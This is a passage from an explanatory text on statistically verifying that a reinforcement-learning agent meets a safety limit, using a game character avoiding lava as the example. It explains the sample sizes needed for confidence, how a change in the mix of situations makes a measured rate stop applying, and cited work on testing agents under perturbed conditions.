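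People can also watch a random sample of episodes. If the indicator matches their judgement in all 59 episodes of a sample, the designer can be 95% confident that the indicator is misleading in less than 5% of episodes. A sample of this size is enough to detect a common fault but too small to confirm a 1% limit.

### Changed conditions

A percentage also depends on the mix of situations in which the designer measured it. If arenas with a wide lava field became four times as common after a game update, the agent in the constructed example would spend 4% of its steps in lava instead of 1%, with no change in its policy. A designer who had measured each type of arena separately could predict this by recalculating the average for the new mix, but would have no rate to use for a new type of arena.

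Roy and colleagues limit their method to environments whose distribution is fixed. For language models, Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Ramirez and colleagues note that few methods address the gap between meeting a requirement in training and meeting it after deployment.

The available remedy is to test the agent under conditions that differ from training and retrain it if it fails. Curcio and colleagues trained and verified new controllers with random errors of about 1% in the sensors and motors. With these errors, the guaranteed minimum reward was 10% lower for the humanoid and 27% lower for a two-legged walker. The certificates cover only errors of the size and kind that the researchers simulated, so they would not cover a broken sensor or a slippery floor.

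For each new condition, the designer has to decide how far it should depart from training and whether the original percentage still applies. A character that must avoid lava in 99% of episodes on familiar maps might reasonably be allowed to touch it in 3% of episodes on unfamiliar ones. Confirming the 3% limit takes 99 episodes without a violation, while keeping the limit at 1% would take 299 for each new condition.
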